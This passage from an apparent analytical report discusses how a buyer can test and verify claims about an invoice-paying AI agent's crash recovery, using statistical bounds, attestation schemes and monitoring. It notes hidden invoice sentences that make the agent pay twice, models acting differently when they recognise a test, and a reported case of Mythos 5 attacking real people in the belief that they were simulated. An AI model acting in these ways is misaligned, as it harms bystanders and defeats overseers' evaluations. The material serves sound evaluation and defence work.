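| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Approximation, 3/n | Duplicates a year at that rate |
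|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 5 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

Sixty runs may be enough for an agent that pays for office supplies. If the agent pays building contractors, even one duplicate payment every five years could be expensive, although the true rate may be far below the bound.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the vendor fixes the fault, the fix creates a new version, and its count of runs starts at zero.

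Selective reporting can also invalidate the calculation. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. If its vendor runs ten batches of 60, the chance that at least one batch has no failures rises to 38%. A buyer who sees only that batch will be misled even though the result is accurate, so the vendor has to disclose every batch it ran.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Sixty runs on the same simple invoice mostly show how the agent handles that invoice. The tester should draw invoices at random from the company's past work, including long ones, foreign ones and ones with errors.

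### Why the bound does not hold against attackers

Representative test runs can miss attacks because attackers choose their invoices deliberately. Suppose a certain sentence, hidden in an invoice, always makes the agent pay twice. Honest suppliers would never write it, so the agent could pass 3,000 representative runs and then fail every time a fraudster used it. Testers have to search for such sentences. The search produces a list of attacks that worked or failed, which can't be turned into a failure rate for the next attacker.

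Zhou is too optimistic about what replaying requests can establish. In the paper, a dishonest operator swaps the agreed model for another, and a checker replays recorded requests and compares the outputs. If 50 replays match, the checker can be 99% confident that the substitute model differs on at most about 9% of requests. Zhou calls this a "safety certificate". The calculation is correct for requests drawn from the same mix, but it doesn't show which requests make up the 9%, so an operator could save the different behaviour for the largest payments.

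### What has to accompany the result

"Passed 300 of 300" is another bare declaration until the reader knows what passed and how. The company should ask for these details:

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent 2.3, with exact versions of its model, prompts, framework and tools | Khan withdrew a finding about CrewAI that came from a loosely specified installation |
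| Configuration | Storage, time limits, permissions and the bank's rule on references | A setting can remove the protection |
| Method | The cases, how the tester chose invoices, and a number of runs fixed beforehand | Others can repeat the test |
| Raw record | Ledger and logs from every run, including abandoned ones | Exposes selective reporting |
| Independence | Who paid, who ran the test and who could change the report | Shows how much the vendor controlled |
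| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if something relevant changes | The result describes the past |

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is a good model for the entry on independence. At the top, Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" and describe the access they had. They also say that the company's feedback led to minor wording changes and an improvement in method, but did not change any conclusion. Readers can use these details to judge how far to discount the review, which they could not do from the label "independent" alone.

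Retesting everything after each small change would be wasteful. The changed part of the agent determines which tests the company needs to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The 300 runs, plus each crash case once |
| New framework version or storage | Every crash and approval case |
| New tool | A fresh trace, then crash cases for any new writes |
| New bank, or new rules at the old one | Third crash point and repeated references |
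| No known change | Everything, when the result expires |

Software can enforce part of an agent's declaration. Zhou proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a digital fingerprint of the complete list of the agent's tools. A service recomputes the fingerprint and denies access if it doesn't match the certificate. Adding a tool therefore invalidates the certificate, but starting a new conversation or changing the user's preferences does not.

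However, the certificate has no separate field for the agent's prompts. If a tool's maker keeps the code private, the fingerprint covers only the public description, such as the tool's name, version and interface. A bank could stop checking references without changing any of these, and the certificate would remain valid. A result therefore needs an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed.

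### Proposals for attaching evidence to claims

A test result that a buyer reads online may also be forged or belong to another version of the agent, or the agent that answers may not be the one that was tested. Four proposals address these problems, but none includes a crash test of the kind described above.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a registry that ties each piece of evidence to one version of an agent and links it to files an auditor can examine. The registry checks an agent's description when the vendor publishes it. A log that nobody can rewrite records when an agent becomes outdated or its publisher revokes it, and searches take this into account by default. Pautsch and colleagues want searches to rank agents by evidence rather than popularity, which would help a buyer who now finds "rollback" by keyword. Third-party evidence is optional, though, so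 the linked file could record a poor test by the vendor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address impersonation in *AgentDID*. An issuer signs a credential stating what an agent can do. To check the credential, another agent sends a fresh random number, which the first agent must sign together with the credential. A reply copied from last week would contain the wrong number. AgentDID also challenges the agent about its current state, such as its workload, because a credential can't show that. In trials on a test blockchain, delays were a matter of seconds and fees were below a dollar. But Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer does its job correctly, which for rollback would mean testing the agent's ability to roll back before signing the credential.

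In *Pramāṇa*, a format from Kadaboina (2026), an agent's statement about its own ability is a "citation" with the agent as the source, which Kadaboina classes as weak grounding, whereas an ability that a third party has probed is a "measurement", which is strong grounding. Software can then recheck each claim against its recorded source and return "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

Those labels could mislead a hurried reader. Checking a citation means fetching the source and confirming that it contains the quoted words. If the vendor's website still has the sentence "supports rollback", the citation can come back as "verified" whether or not rollback works. Kadaboina assumes that sources are honest and acknowledges that the format doesn't stop anyone from fabricating a source they control. A buyer should therefore filter by the type of claim before looking at the verdict.

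TessIndex is the only one of the four that requires the agent to do something before it can be listed as verified. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) describe the procedure in *TessIndex*:

1. The agent's creator selects the rules that the agent's proofs must satisfy from a shared library.
2. The agent receives an example task and carries it out inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that can attest which program ran.
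3. Software checks the proofs that the agent produced against the selected rules.
4. If the proofs and the hardware's attestation are both valid, the agent gets the status "Verified". The owner has to renew parts of the record periodically, and TessIndex may mark the agent as expired if that doesn't happen.

This demonstration is real but small, since by the formula above, one clean run puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 95%. Protected hardware also cannot detect what happens at the bank. If the agent supplies its own log as proof, the check may be self-attested, and even a receipt signed by the bank would prove one payment without ruling out a second. Zhou adds that most language model services lack such hardware, and that an agent with a valid attestation can still acquire new tools.

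| Proposal | What it secures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHub | The evidence belongs to this version | The test behind the evidence was good |
| AgentDID | The credential belongs to this agent, and the reply is fresh | The issuer checked before signing |
| Pramāṇa | The claim matches its recorded source | The source is honest |
| TessIndex | The expected program ran and its proofs fit the rules | The task and rules would expose the fault |

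A company could combine them. An outside laboratory would run the 27 cases and 300 repetitions. AgentHub would tie the report to version 2.3, and AgentDID would help show that the credential the laboratory issued belongs to the agent now asking for access to the bank.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) suggests going further by attaching a proof to each action. The company would write its policy as a formal condition, for example that the payment amount equals the approved amount. The agent would send each payment with a cryptographic proof that it meets the condition, and the bank could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work. This would prevent some mistakes that testing can only count. But a proof that "no earlier transfer exists for this invoice" covers only the records used to produce it. If the crash left the first transfer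 out of those records, the proof would still be valid and the supplier would be paid twice.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of this evidence depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as it will in use. The AI Security Institute reported that two Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research in its tests, but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

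Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how large the influence was or which way it went, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

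Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent runs into a warning or a restriction during a long task. Contrary to what one might expect, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

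This suggests making the invoice agent's test look like ordinary work. If the test folder is called "speed benchmark", the model may skip a check it would normally make.

A failure is informative even if the model suspected it was being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model believed. The company should likewise reject the excuse that the agent paid twice because it thought the bank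 was fake.

### Why the checkpoint tests hold up better

The possibility that a model recognized a test casts doubt on a clean result mainly where the result depends on the model's choices. A checkpoint store is ordinary code, so whether it writes the approval to disk before the crash doesn't depend on whether the model recognized the test. Khan's main tests did not involve a model, so this doubt does not apply to them.

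The two are harder to separate in a complete agent. After a restart, a model that suspects it is being tested might check the bank's records before paying, but skip that check at work. The tester can remove this uncertainty by replacing the model with a short script that always makes the worst choice, which is to try to pay again after every restart, with a new reference if the software allows one. If there is still only one transfer, the code is preventing the second payment and should do so whatever the model decides. If there are two, the company is relying on the model's judgement, and the 300 runs are its only evidence about that judgement.

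This is also a reason to build the agent so that its payment tool derives the reference from the invoice number and the model cannot change it. An assessor then has to check a few lines of code rather than the model's behaviour. A dishonest vendor could still prepare its code for a known test, as eClinicalWorks did.

### What monitoring in use adds

OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each method has its own shortcomings, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). For the company paying invoices, the simplest monitor is a daily comparison of the bank's transfers with the list of invoices. This covers real invoices, real crashes and whatever fraudsters send, so there is no need to ask whether the test was representative.

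The comparison is slow, however. At 20 crashes a year, the company would need three years without a duplicate to reach the 5% bound that 60 test runs give in an afternoon, and the agent would have to stay unchanged throughout. The comparison also finds a duplicate only after the money has gone, unless the company holds payments for a few hours.

More ambitious monitors use another AI model to read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block harmful steps. They can catch what a count of transfers can't, such as an agent changing a supplier's bank details without permission. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening across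 AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the institute had anticipated. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

The company should therefore treat monitoring as a supplement to the test. The daily count is the more reliable of the two kinds of monitoring because it uses the bank's records.

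### How much reliance each level of evidence justifies

The company can verify a claim about the checkpoint code by running each case once, provided that it controls the test and the ledger. It needs the repeated runs to verify a claim about anything the model decides.

| Evidence | What a buyer may conclude | What it justifies for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports rollback" | The vendor wants to be known for some kind of rollback | A place on the shortlist and a list of questions |
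| Precise, signed claim for version 2.3 | The vendor has committed itself to something that can fail | A contract clause and a test plan |
| One successful run by the vendor | The feature worked once, in that situation | A trial with test money |
| All 27 cases run by the vendor, with raw records and broken versions | The code probably works, if the records are complete | Small live payments, after the buyer has repeated a few cases |
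| All 27 cases run once by the buyer or an outside tester | Verified claim about the checkpoint code, for this version and configuration | Relying on recovery where the code prevents a second transfer whatever the model does |
| The same, plus 300 representative runs without a failure | Verified claim that the model causes a duplicate in at most about 1% of recoveries, attackers aside | Normal live payments, with a daily count and retesting after changes |
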